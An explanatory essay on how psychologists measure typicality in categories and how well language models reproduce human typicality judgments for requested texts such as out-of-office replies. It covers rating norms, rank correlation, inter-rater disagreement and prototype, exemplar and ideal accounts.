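# Do language models share human judgments of what is typical in everyday requests?

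## What typicality is and how it is measured in people

In the psychology of concepts, typicality is how good an example of a category people judge something to be. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Texts that people ask one another to write also vary in typicality. Thousands of texts would satisfy the request "write an out-of-office reply". One gives the dates of an absence and names a colleague to contact. Another is a haiku about being at the beach until Monday. Both tell the sender not to wait for an answer, but most readers would judge the first to be the better example of an out-of-office reply.

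Psychologists have studied such judgments since the early 1970s, mostly with birds, fruit and furniture. The judgments have a new use now that language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, write emails, recipes and packing lists on request. People rarely specify which of many possible emails they want, so the result depends on how the model ranks the possibilities and whether people would rank them the same way. A task concept is the category that such a request names, such as "packing list". An item is any member of a category. A typicality gradient is the ranking of a category's items from most to least typical, and how steeply typicality falls along that ranking.

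### What typicality is not

An item can belong to a category without being typical of it. A penguin, for example, is clearly a bird but a poor example of one. Membership and typicality are most closely related at a category's edge. In *Natural Categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students to decide which items belonged to various categories and another 24 to rate how typical the items were. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, an item of middling typicality, and often changed their own answers about it from one session to the next.

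Quality is also different from typicality. A witty auto-reply can be the best one a sender has read all year and still be unusual. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1975) warned her raters that someone might rather own a Pekinese than a retriever and still see that the retriever is the "doggier" dog. The warning was sensible, because "how good an example is it?" can easily sound like a question about merit. Researchers have mostly treated ratings of goodness and typicality as interchangeable, but *Ideals Aren't Always Typical* (Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel, 2006) showed that the two can differ.

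Typicality also differs from frequency. Chickens outnumber every other bird on Earth, but few people would give one as their best example of a bird. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter in an open textbook, attributes the robin's typicality to the features it shares with many other birds (it is small, flies, sings and nests in trees), not to how common robins are. This is only one account of where typicality comes from.

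Finally, familiarity is how well a particular person knows an item. An employee may see her firm's auto-reply every week and still recognise that its three paragraphs of legal disclaimer make it atypical. However, familiarity does raise typicality ratings. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* reports that older men found hunting a more representative sport than younger participants did, and suggests greater familiarity as a possible reason.

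### Ratings, lists and response times

The most direct way to measure typicality is to ask people to rate it, and the ratings that later researchers use most come from Rosch's 1975 study. She wanted everyday categories whose members could be shown in pictures. Starting from the more common concrete nouns in a standard sample of written English, she found only 17 categories with enough members and dropped seven, some because the category name was ambiguous ("animal" often means "mammal"). That left fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. Her 209 raters, all students and native English speakers, scored 50 to 60 items in each category from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). On the furniture list, chair and sofa came first, love seat tenth, lamp thirty-first and telephone sixtieth.

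When Rosch split the raters into two random halves, their average ratings correlated at .97 or higher in every category. Averages over a hundred people can still hide a good deal of disagreement between any two of them. Six of the categories had appeared in an earlier study of hers with only six items each, and those items kept the same order of typicality when she scattered them through the much longer lists.

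Later papers disagree on how many items she used. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) reports 565, and its category counts, from 50 vehicles to 60 each of furniture, tools, toys and weapons, add up to that total. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports 552. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) lists between 42 and 54 items per category, for a total of at most 540. Probably 565 is the full list and the others are trimmed versions. The differences are small, but they mean that the papers' results are based on slightly different sets of items.

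A more serious weakness is that the scale does not separate poor examples from non-members. Rosch told raters to use 7 both for a very poor example and for something that was "not a member at all", so a 7 could mean an unusual bird or something that is not a bird. More recent ratings have the same problem. In *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, Banks and Connell (2022) used a scale from 1 (very poor example) to 5 (very good). "Nine" averaged 1.83 as a prime number and "rabbit" averaged 1.42 as a rodent, although neither belongs to its category.

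A researcher can ask people to list members of a category and count the answers, instead of asking for opinions. The resulting tables, which show how many people named each item, are called production norms. According to *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* (Zheng, Brady and colleagues, 2026), the most widely used set is still the one that William Battig and William Montague published in 1969, based on 442 American students' answers for 56 categories. Rosch chose the items for her ratings from this set. She took every item that at least ten of the students had named and filled up her lists with a random selection of rarer answers, so her raters never saw an item that no student had named.

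Category norms can become outdated, some more than others. James Van Overschelde, Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky repeated and extended the American norms in 2004, with more than 600 people for each category. Banks and Connell report that the four most frequent colours were the same as in 1969 (blue, red, green and yellow), but that production frequencies for types of dance were almost unrelated in the two sets. Ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop had replaced waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot. In *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States*, Castro, Curley and Hertzog (2021) retested 70 categories from earlier norms with 246 adults in three age groups. For some categories, the groups agreed closely on how often people named each item but differed significantly in the ordering of the items, so the researchers doubted that the usual measure captures everything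 about typicality.

How often people name an item differs from how often they name it first. In a 1988 Australian study of 620 people, described by Zheng and colleagues, 415 listed "sparrow" as a bird but only 80 listed it first. The count of first answers, or first-rank frequency, is the closest measure in these norms to what happens when someone asks for one email and gets one. Neither count can replace a typicality rating. When Banks and Connell had a separate group rate the typicality of most of the items in their norms, the ratings correlated only moderately with both counts. People tended to name more typical items more often and earlier, but their lists also depended on what they happened to remember within a minute.

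Response times measure typicality without asking people for opinions or lists. Participants read a sentence such as "a robin is a bird" and decide as fast as possible whether it is true. Misra and colleagues report that in 1973 experiments by Rosch and by Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith, people confirmed such sentences faster for typical items than for atypical ones. The correct answer is "true" for both robins and penguins, so response times reveal a difference that the answers do not. This also makes it harder to dismiss typicality ratings as something people invent because a psychologist gave them a scale. Typicality affects reasoning too. People who learn that robins have some unfamiliar property extend it to all birds more readily than people who learn the same thing about penguins.

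None of these datasets covers emails or packing lists. Rosch required that a picture could show every item, which would have excluded both. Banks and Connell included 50 abstract categories, but the closest to a text that somebody might request are "book genre" and "reading material". Of the three measures, ratings are the easiest to apply to task concepts. Response times are the least suitable, because a long email takes longer to read however typical it is.

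### Order and steepness

Once people and a model have each scored the same items, the usual way to compare them is rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ (rho). It is 1 when two orderings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The calculation replaces scores with ranks, takes the difference d between each item's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. With n items and no ties,

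ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Take five out-of-office replies and three panels of raters, with invented scores out of 100:

| Reply | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of absence and a colleague to contact | 95 | 91 | 62 |
| Dates of absence only | 90 | 94 | 61 |
| "I am away and will answer when I return" | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| A long account of the holiday | 20 | 14 | 59 |
| A haiku | 15 | 18 | 58 |

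Panel A ranks the replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from top to bottom, and panel B ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four replies differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Panel C ranks the replies in the same order as panel A, so ρ = 1 for those two panels.

By this measure, C matches A better than B does, which is wrong for most purposes. B's scores are always within six points of A's, while C gives the standard reply and the haiku nearly the same score. If someone chose which reply to send in proportion to these scores, they would send the haiku about 5% of the time using A's scores and 19% of the time using C's. Two gradients can therefore have the same order, and so ρ = 1, but differ greatly in steepness. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves but has a similar problem. It is 0.97 for A and C, because shrinking all the differences by the same factor doesn't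 change it.

Steepness has to be measured separately. Misra and colleagues split each category at its median into typical and atypical items and compared the average scores of the two halves. The gap between the halves was smaller in the models they tested than in people. They first had to rescale all the scores to run from 0 to 1, because probabilities and seven-point ratings are on different scales. Some such step is hard to avoid, but it can hide differences in steepness. For example, if panel C's scores were rescaled separately in this way, they would also run from 1 down to 0.

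Another limitation of rank correlation is that it gives no extra weight to the top of the list. Swapping the first two of five items lowers ρ by 0.1, the same as swapping the last two. In a list of 60, the swap lowers ρ by less than 0.0001. Two orderings can therefore agree almost perfectly and still disagree about the best example, which is the only one that matters to someone who asks for a single email.

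Agreement between norms also depends on which items are compared. When Banks and Connell compared their British production norms with the 2004 American norms, the correlation (ρ) was .35 if they counted an item missing from one set as zero in that set, and .72 if they kept only items that appeared in both.

### Language models in brief

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by picking a continuation according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers can read the probabilities directly, for example to check whether "bird" is more probable after "A robin is a" than after "A penguin is a". Internally, the model represents words and texts as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Shani and colleagues distinguish static embeddings, which are the same wherever a word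 occurs, from contextual ones, which the model computes from the surrounding sentence. A base model has learned only to predict text, usually from an enormous collection of it. Given "write an out-of-office reply", it may well continue with more instructions, as if the line came from a list of office chores. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, training it further to imitate example replies. In preference training, which typically follows, people or other AI models judge which of several replies is better, and the developers train the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones.

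## How far people agree about what is typical

Rosch's two halves of raters agreed almost perfectly partly because averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to each rater. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made this point in a 1987 chapter, *The Instability of Graded Structure*. According to a summary of the chapter's figures in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2016), mean typicality ratings may have a reliability above .90, but the ratings of two individuals correlate at only .3 to .6 on average.

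People agree with their own earlier judgments much more than with other people's. According to *Barsalou* (2012), a summary of the chapter on an academic blog, people's second ratings correlated with their first at about .92 after an hour, .87 after a day and .80 after a week or more. If people differed only because they rated carelessly, a person's second ratings would match their first no better than they match a stranger's. They match much better, so people must have somewhat different but fairly stable views of what is typical. Hampton and Passanisi describe a 1984 study that found the same pattern when Bellezza had people list members of categories twice, a week apart. Consistency was .69 within a person and .44 between people.

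Barsalou also found that groups such as students and professors differ in what they find typical, but that people are surprisingly good at rating items as another group would. The blog's author suspects that this result depends heavily on details of the test materials. If it holds up, people know more than one typicality gradient for the same category and can switch between them. Some requests require this switch. For example, a professor who asks for a sample email from a student wants one that students would find typical.

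### Disagreement about membership

People also disagree about whether many items other than bookends belong to a category at all. The students in *Natural categories* judged 540 pairs of items and categories. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, the students sided with the minority on 17% of the questions and changed their own answers on 12% a month later. A 2006 replication found 19% and 10%. A list with more borderline items would give higher percentages.

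Verheyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 60 Belgian students and 132 items, most of them borderline. Three categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were tied to a purpose, such as "things you rescue from a burning house". The purpose-based categories are closer to a packing list than Rosch's categories are. When asked again a month later, the students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only eight items got the same answer from each student both times, all of them clear members: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe, hammer and, for the burning house, people.

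Two people can disagree about whether hiking is a sport because one demands more exertion than the other, or because one thinks sports are about exertion and the other thinks they are about competition. Hampton and Passanisi describe an earlier study by Verheyen and Storms that found the second kind of disagreement. One group of people counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40% of the time, and another group showed the reverse pattern. If the groups were equally large and exact mirror images, hiking and darts would both average 60%, which doesn't reflect what either group thinks.

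The same person can also switch criteria. Verheyen and colleagues used a statistical model to group their students by criterion, and 73% of the students changed group for at least one of the six categories within the month. The 73% is not an estimate for categories in general, because the researchers picked categories that already had two groups in earlier data.

### How many versions of a concept there are

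Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a single concept, either an animal or an American politician. Someone who got "finch" answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", one for every pair of the other nine animals in the study. Each question came up twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

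People repeated their own answers 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But when a question has only two possible answers, random pairs must agree about half the time or more, however the answers split. A simple share of matching answers could not be as low as 33%, so the figure is probably some other measure of agreement.

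The count of versions comes from a statistical model that sorts people into groups by their answers, and it does not depend on that figure. The model favours few groups, but also groups whose members answer alike, and it allows for the 12% of answers that people change when they see a question again. With up to 100 people per concept, it gave 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

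A sample of 100 people will miss rare versions. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they catch. If many groups in the sample have only one member, the sample probably missed others. In its basic form, the method adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For example, a sample of ten groups, four with one member and two with two, would give an estimate of about 14. For the real concepts, the estimates ranged from roughly 5 to 50 versions. The paper's abstract summarizes this range as "at least ten to thirty".

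The chance that two random people shared the same version of a concept was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged features instead of similarities, found similar numbers of versions, with 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were split on whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about what "graceful" means.

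Participants had little idea how much others differed from them. On most questions they guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, whatever the true proportion was. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. This is a problem for anyone who writes requests, because someone who assumes most people share her idea of a packing list has little reason to describe it.

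Neither experiment measured typicality, so the results do not show that people have 5 to 13 typicality gradients per animal. Hampton and Passanisi tested whether people who rate typicality alike also agree on which features matter most to a category. They found no such relationship in five samples.

### The ceiling for a model

Disagreement between people limits how well any single gradient can fit them. Suppose that each person's ratings are the sum of a gradient that everyone shares and a personal remainder, and that one person's remainder is unrelated to another's. The correlation between two people, r, is then the fraction of the variation in ratings that comes from the shared gradient. Psychologists call r the single-rater reliability. Averaging over k raters keeps the shared gradient and shrinks the remainders. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, which is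 the correlation to expect between it and the average of k other raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.45, near the middle of Barsalou's range, and 20 raters, R = 9/9.55 = 0.94.

A model that reproduced the shared gradient perfectly would have a correlation of √R, or 0.97, with the 20-person average. The correlation would be slightly below 1 because the average still contains a little of the raters' personal remainders. The model's correlation with any one person would be only √r, or 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of Barsalou's range.

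| Correlation between two people | Reliability of a 20-person average | Perfect group model against the average | Perfect group model against one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The formula also reconciles Rosch's result with Barsalou's. Two averages of about 104 people each can correlate at .97 even if two individuals correlate at only about .24.

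A request usually comes from one person, so the last column is the one that matters to a user. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.97 means that the model and the average put about 92% of pairs of items in the same order. At 0.67, the model and the user agree on only about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Raising the model's correlation with the average from 0.90 to the maximum of 0.97 would raise its expected correlation with one person only from about 0.62 to 0.67.

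Information about the user could help more. The limit of 0.67 applies only to a model that uses the same gradient for everyone. People's ratings correlate at about 0.80 with their own ratings a week or more later, so a model that captured someone's stable preferences could reach a correlation of √0.80, or about 0.89, with that person's ratings. On these figures, 45% of the variation in a person's ratings is shared with other people, 35% is personal but stable, and 20% changes from one occasion to the next.

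All this assumes that people's personal remainders are unrelated to one another, but the two groups of sports raters show that this is not always true. When people fall into such groups, the average depends on how many from each group took part. The same can happen when a study pools speakers of different languages.

### Group fit and individual fit

*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared language models with a group of people and with its individual members. The group was eight people who had rated every possible pair of 67 objects for how closely related they were in meaning. The researchers gave the models the same instructions and words. They ran each model several times under different surnames, such as "Ms. Olson", to simulate a group of participants.

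OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to the human average, with a rank correlation of .74, or .758 without the surnames. Pairs of people correlated at between .363 and .654, with a median of .504. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's, because they compare individuals with each other rather than with an average. With r = .504, the formulas above give an expected correlation of about .66 between one person and the average of the other seven. GPT-4o's correlation was higher, so the model was probably a better guide to the group than a typical member was. Its correlation was still well below the ceiling for an average of eight people, which is about .94.

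The best match between any simulated participant and any real one was .633, for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, compared with .758 at the group level. Even a perfect model of the group would reach only about .71 against a typical individual. Many simulated participants agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other. Human disagreement therefore explains much of the drop from group to individual, and would cause it with any model.

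GPT-4o's ratings hardly changed when the simulated participants were given different surnames, while the eight people differed a good deal. GPT-3.5 came closer to the human level of variation, but its fit to the average was much worse, at .456 to .521. None of the models combined a good fit to the group with human-like variation between individuals. The sample was small and the models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the method of checking both the average and the variation.

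It is unclear whether using several different models in place of several people would get round this problem. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as concreteness and morality. About 17% of the variation in the ratings came from stable differences in how particular models rated particular words, rather than from random variation or a general tendency to give high or low scores. The study did not test whether these differences resemble the differences between people. The models' average correlations with human norms were moderate, from .48 to .67.

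Data about a particular person may not be enough to capture that person's judgments. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) examined eight models, each of which predicts how one person's brain responds to images. The models preserved the differences between the eight people's measured brain responses, but those differences did not correspond to the differences in which images the people judged to be similar.

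## Three accounts of where typicality comes from

Naming a contact makes an out-of-office reply more typical, and writing it as a haiku makes it less so. Psychologists have three main explanations for such differences. In prototype theory, people compare an item with a prototype, a summary of the category's usual features. In exemplar theory, they compare it with exemplars, the particular instances they remember. In the third explanation, they judge how close it comes to an ideal, the feature value that would best serve the category's purpose, whether or not any real item has it. The three explanations often predict that the same item will be judged most typical, but their predictions can differ for something made on request.

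### Family resemblance and prototypes

Much of the evidence for prototypes goes back to *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975). The paper took up the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word refers to may belong together without having any one feature in common, like a family in which some relatives share a nose and others a chin. If letters stand for features, four items might be AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the next, but no feature belongs to all four.

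Rosch and Mervis had 400 students list the features of 120 items, 20 from each of six categories for which Rosch already had typicality ratings. Twenty students described each item, and each student had a minute and a half per item. Two judges removed features that were clearly false. If students had listed a feature for one item and overlooked it for another, the judges credited the second item too. A feature's score was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its features' scores. In the example with letters, A and E each score 1 and B, C and D each score 2, so the family resemblance is 4 for BC and CD and 3 for AB and DE.

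People had also rated the items with more family resemblance as more typical. The rank correlation ranged from .84 for vegetables to .94 for weapons. Yet in two of the categories no feature applied to all 20 items, and in the other four only one did. For fruit it was "you eat it", which also applies to bread. Most of the overlap was among the most typical items. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought this might explain why people kept insisting that all members of a category share many features, even when they couldn't name any, since someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars and trucks, which do have a lot in common.

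The pattern also held for pictures of single objects, with correlations from .69 for lamps to .94 for cars. But nobody can tell from real categories whether overlap causes typicality, because both existed before the experiment. Rosch and Mervis therefore made up categories of letter strings and controlled the overlap. People found strings with more family resemblance easier to learn and rated them as more prototypical.

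These results fit exemplar theory just as well, and Rosch and Mervis did not claim to have shown how people arrive at their judgments. One way to get an item's score is to look up each of its features in a summary table of totals. Another is to compare the item with every member of the category, itself included, and add up the features they share. AB shares two features with itself and one with BC, which again makes 3. A summary and a full set of memories give the same score as long as similarity is a simple count of shared features.

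### Exemplars

Exemplar theory makes different predictions because it measures similarity differently. In Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer's 1978 version, each mismatching feature multiplies similarity by a factor between 0 and 1, so one close match can count for more than several distant ones. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from the 1980s, extends the idea to features that vary by degree. *Modeling Typicality* (Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms, 2008) uses the same measure of similarity for both theories, which makes the two theories easy to compare.

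Each item is a point in a space with M dimensions, and x_ik is the position of item i on dimension k. The distance between items i and j is

d_ij = c (Σ_k w_k |x_ik − x_jk|^r)^(1/r),

where the sum runs over the M dimensions. The weight w_k is the attention a person pays to dimension k, and the weights add up to 1. The constant c sets how much any difference matters. With r = 2 the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance, and with r = 1 it adds up the differences on each dimension. Similarity, η (eta), falls off exponentially with distance:

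η_ij = exp(−d_ij).

It is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. In exemplar theory, the typicality T of item i in category A is its summed similarity to all n stored members of the category:

T_iA = η_i1 + η_i2 + … + η_in.

In prototype theory, it is the item's similarity to a single point P, usually the average of the members on every dimension:

T_iA = η_iP.

Suppose someone remembers six out-of-office replies. Three name a contact but contain no joke, and the other three contain a joke but name no contact. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Let r = 1, give both features a weight of ½, and set c to about 3.22, so that each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2.

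A new reply with a contact and no joke matches three of the remembered replies on both features, so its similarity to each is 1. It differs from the other three on both features, so its similarity to each of those is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Its typicality is 3 + 0.12 = 3.12. A reply with both a contact and a joke differs from all six on one feature, so its typicality is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. The exemplar model therefore gives much higher scores to the two familiar kinds of reply than to a mixture of them.

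The average of the six replies has half a contact and half a joke. All four possible combinations are equally far from this average, so the prototype model gives each of them 0.2. Moving the prototype does not fix this, because its distances to the two familiar kinds always add up to the same total as its distances to the two unfamiliar kinds (both features, or neither). The familiar kinds therefore can't both be closer to the prototype than the unfamiliar ones.

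The difference matters less when one kind of reply dominates. If five of the six remembered replies name a contact and one has a joke, both models rank "contact, no joke" clearly first. Their predictions differ most for categories with several distinct kinds of member.

### Ideals

Neither formula includes the purpose of an out-of-office reply. Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to take from a burning house. Children, the cat and a box of photographs have little else in common. These ad hoc categories still have typicality gradients, which are as robust as those of ordinary categories, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories*. Barsalou thought that the gradient runs from a category's best members through unclear cases to the clearest non-members.

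In 1985 Barsalou compared three possible predictors of typicality. The first, central tendency, was an item's similarity to the other members of the category, much like family resemblance. The second was closeness to an ideal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, which hardly any food achieves. The third was how often people thought an item came up as a member of the category, rather than how common the item is overall.

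Central tendency was the strongest predictor of typicality for ordinary categories such as fruit. For the purpose-based categories, closeness to ideals predicted typicality, but central tendency did not. How often an item appears as a member of the category helped predict typicality in both kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that later studies found ideals matter in ordinary, social and consumer categories too. Voorspoels and colleagues cite a 2000 study of tree experts in which extremes of height and weediness predicted the experts' ratings better than similarity to the average tree did.

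Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, turned ideals into a formula. Instead of a point, the ideal is a direction in the space, with coordinates v_k, and an item is more typical the further it lies in that direction:

T_iA = Σ_k v_k x_ik / √(Σ_k v_k²).

An out-of-office reply is supposed to tell people when they will get an answer and whom to ask in the meantime. Of the two features in the example, only the contact serves that purpose. If the joke neither helps nor hurts, v is 1 for the contact and 0 for the joke. The three accounts then give these scores, which are comparable only within a column:

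| Reply | Average prototype | Exemplars | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, no joke | 0.2 | 3.12 | 1 |
| Contact and joke | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Joke, no contact | 0.2 | 3.12 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

"Contact and joke" ties for first place under the ideal model, although the person in the example has never seen such a reply. "Joke, no contact" drops from joint first to joint last, although half the replies in memory are like that. The ideal also has no upper limit. If the first dimension measured how much help a reply offers, a reply that named two contacts and explained which questions each could answer might score higher than any reply in memory. The other two models would give it a lower score because it is unusual.

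This is a good reason to doubt that the best example of a requested thing is the average one. If most people forget to name a contact in their out-of-office replies, the average reply doesn't name one, but a person who asks for a reply would probably still want it to include one. Ad hoc categories also resemble very specific requests. Few people remember any packing lists for a week in the Arctic with a toddler, but most could tell a good one from a bad one by thinking about what the cold and a toddler require.

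Still, the average and the ideal are often close. A conventional auto-reply does its job well partly because colleagues recognise it at a glance and find the dates where they expect them. Voorspoels and colleagues also asked their raters to judge goodness, so some of the evidence for ideals may show what people think is good rather than what they think is typical.

### Things that people make

Emails and recipes are artifacts, things that people make, and psychologists have asked whether concepts of artifacts work differently from concepts of natural kinds such as animals. The psychologist Barbara Malt observed that borderline cases of artifacts seem to arise because the categories lack clear boundaries. For example, a television could be furniture or an electrical appliance. She took this as a sign that concepts of natural kinds have something much more like a core than concepts of artifacts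 do.

Function alone does not decide what belongs to a category, although it is the obvious candidate for a core, since a chair is for sitting on. In 1992 Malt and Eric Johnson tested the role of function with descriptions of invented objects. People often refused to call an object by the usual name if it had the right function but strange physical features, and they accepted some objects that looked right but had a different function. Similarly, phoning every likely correspondent before a holiday would serve the purpose of an out-of-office reply, but people wouldn't call it an out-of-office reply.

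Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that the maker's intention matters more. On this account, something is a chair if somebody successfully made it to be a chair, and the haiku about the beach is an out-of-office reply because its author wrote it as one. Bloom's proposal is about category membership, but it also suggests why some members are more typical than others. Readers must infer the author's intention from the text, and the standard reply leaves less doubt about it than the haiku.

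When someone else does the writing, what matters is presumably what the person who asked intended, so the ideal depends on the occasion. An employee who wants an out-of-office reply for a comedy sketch at the office party needs the joke but not the contact. In the formula, v would point towards the joke, and the last column of the table would change completely. The person's memories, and so the other two columns, could stay the same.

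### The odd-number objection

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, questioned whether typicality gradients reveal how people represent categories. They repeated Rosch's rating experiment with four ordinary categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem to have strict definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). For both groups, people rated some members as better examples than others and, in a second experiment, confirmed membership faster for the better examples.

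One possible explanation was that people think some odd numbers belong to the category more than others. To test this, Armstrong and colleagues ran a third experiment, asking new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants said it was not for odd numbers, but then still gave odd numbers graded ratings. Educated adults likewise rate 400 a better even number than 798, though both are divisible by two, which is all that being even requires.

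If even "odd number" has a typicality gradient, then the gradient for fruit can't prove that fruit lacks a definition or that people represent it by a prototype. This seems right, and it counts against a common reading of Rosch's results.

Armstrong and colleagues outlined a dual theory that would explain their findings. In this theory, a concept has a core that determines membership, and people also have a quicker procedure for identifying members, which produces the typicality gradient. The researchers were not satisfied with this as a general solution because they thought lists of features were too poor a tool for describing concepts. The theory also suits odd numbers better than emails, because the core of "odd number" is easy to state, but Malt's work suggests that artifact concepts may not have much of a core.

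Barsalou proposed a simpler explanation, that people compare items by similarity in every category, and this comparison produces a gradient of typicality even when a rule determines membership. Later experiments support this. After people learned to sort objects by an explicit rule, such as size, their memories of particular objects still influenced their ratings of how good an example each one was. The ratings depended heavily on how often they had seen the object.

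The objection limits what a match between people and language models can prove, because a model might rank odd numbers as people do without representing oddness as they do. But people still judge some odd numbers to be more typical than others, and this fact matters most for requests. Every odd number fits the definition equally well, so the definition doesn't help in choosing which one to give.

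### Tests against human ratings

Voorspoels and colleagues tested the prototype and exemplar formulas on 11 categories, five of animals and six of artifacts such as tools and clothing. For each category, 28 people had rated how good an example each item was. The researchers used lists of features, 765 for the animals and 1,295 for the artifacts, to calculate how similar the items were, and placed the items in spaces with two to ten dimensions.

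The exemplar model predicted the ratings better than the average prototype did, except for reptiles in four dimensions and kitchen utensils in two and three. The researchers then let the prototype move to whatever position predicted the ratings best. From three dimensions upwards, this "flying" prototype predicted the ratings better than the exemplar model in every category. In two dimensions, where its position is easy to see, it had usually moved from the average position away from neighbouring categories. Psychologists call such a prototype a caricature. By the same logic, the best example of an apology might contain fewer excuses than the average apology, because excuses make it look like something else.

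The flying prototype's success is less impressive than it sounds. All three models had the same number of adjustable parameters, but the researchers fitted those parameters to the same ratings they used to score the models. A prototype that can sit anywhere in ten dimensions has a lot of freedom to fit the 20 to 33 items in a category.

In 2010, Voorspoels and colleagues used a stricter method that averaged each model's fit over all its possible parameter values, so a flexible model couldn't score well just because one setting happened to fit. This time they compared the exemplar model, the average prototype and the ideal direction, and added ten purpose-based categories.

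| | Ordinary categories | Purpose-based categories |
|---|---|---|
| Categories tested | 11 | 10 |
| Same result in nearly all numbers of dimensions | 9 | 9 |
| Exemplar model best | 8 | 2 |
| Ideal best | 1 | 7 |
| Average prototype best | 0 | 0 |

This largely agrees with Barsalou's results, except that exemplars replace central tendency as the best account of ordinary categories. One of the two purpose-based categories that favoured exemplars was things used to bake an apple pie, with the average prototype close behind. The one category with no consistent best account was things to take to the beach. These two categories come closest to a recipe and a packing list, so the case for ideals is weakest in the categories most relevant to task concepts. However, their members are single items such as apples and towels, not whole recipes and lists, and a list can be typical for reasons unrelated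 to any single item on it.

Birds were the one ordinary category where the ideal fit the ratings better. This result calls for caution because the model uses whatever direction in the space fits the ratings, without anyone having to say what it means. Birds have no obvious purpose, so a good fit does not prove that people are thinking about one when they rate them.

All these ratings were averages over many people, and averaging can make prototypes look like exemplars. Suppose nobody in an office stores individual replies. For half the staff, the prototype of an out-of-office reply has a contact and no joke, and for the other half it has a joke and no contact. With the same formula as before, the average rating is 0.52 for each of the two familiar kinds and 0.2 for each of the others. These are one sixth of the exemplar scores in the worked example, so nobody could tell from the averages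 which theory was true. The same research team had already addressed this problem in a study of 12 other categories by also fitting the models to each person's own ratings. The exemplar model still did better than the average prototype.

People may not need many exemplars to judge typicality. Voorspoels, Storms and Vanpaemel (2012) studied combined concepts, which are closer to the way people phrase requests ("a short apology to a customer" rather than "an apology"). Five to ten stored exemplars predicted typicality best, about as many as earlier work had found for simple concepts.

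For images, it is still unclear which account is right. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, reused an experiment in which people saw five pictures from the same category and picked the most and the least typical. Between 30 and 33 people judged each set, and the analysis covered 785 categories. The researchers took embeddings of the pictures from five neural networks, each trained on a different task, and used each network's embeddings to score typicality in three ways: by closeness to the category's average, by closeness to many individual members, and by position along an axis that separates the category from others. The axis gives the highest scores to extreme items rather than central ones, much as an ideal does.

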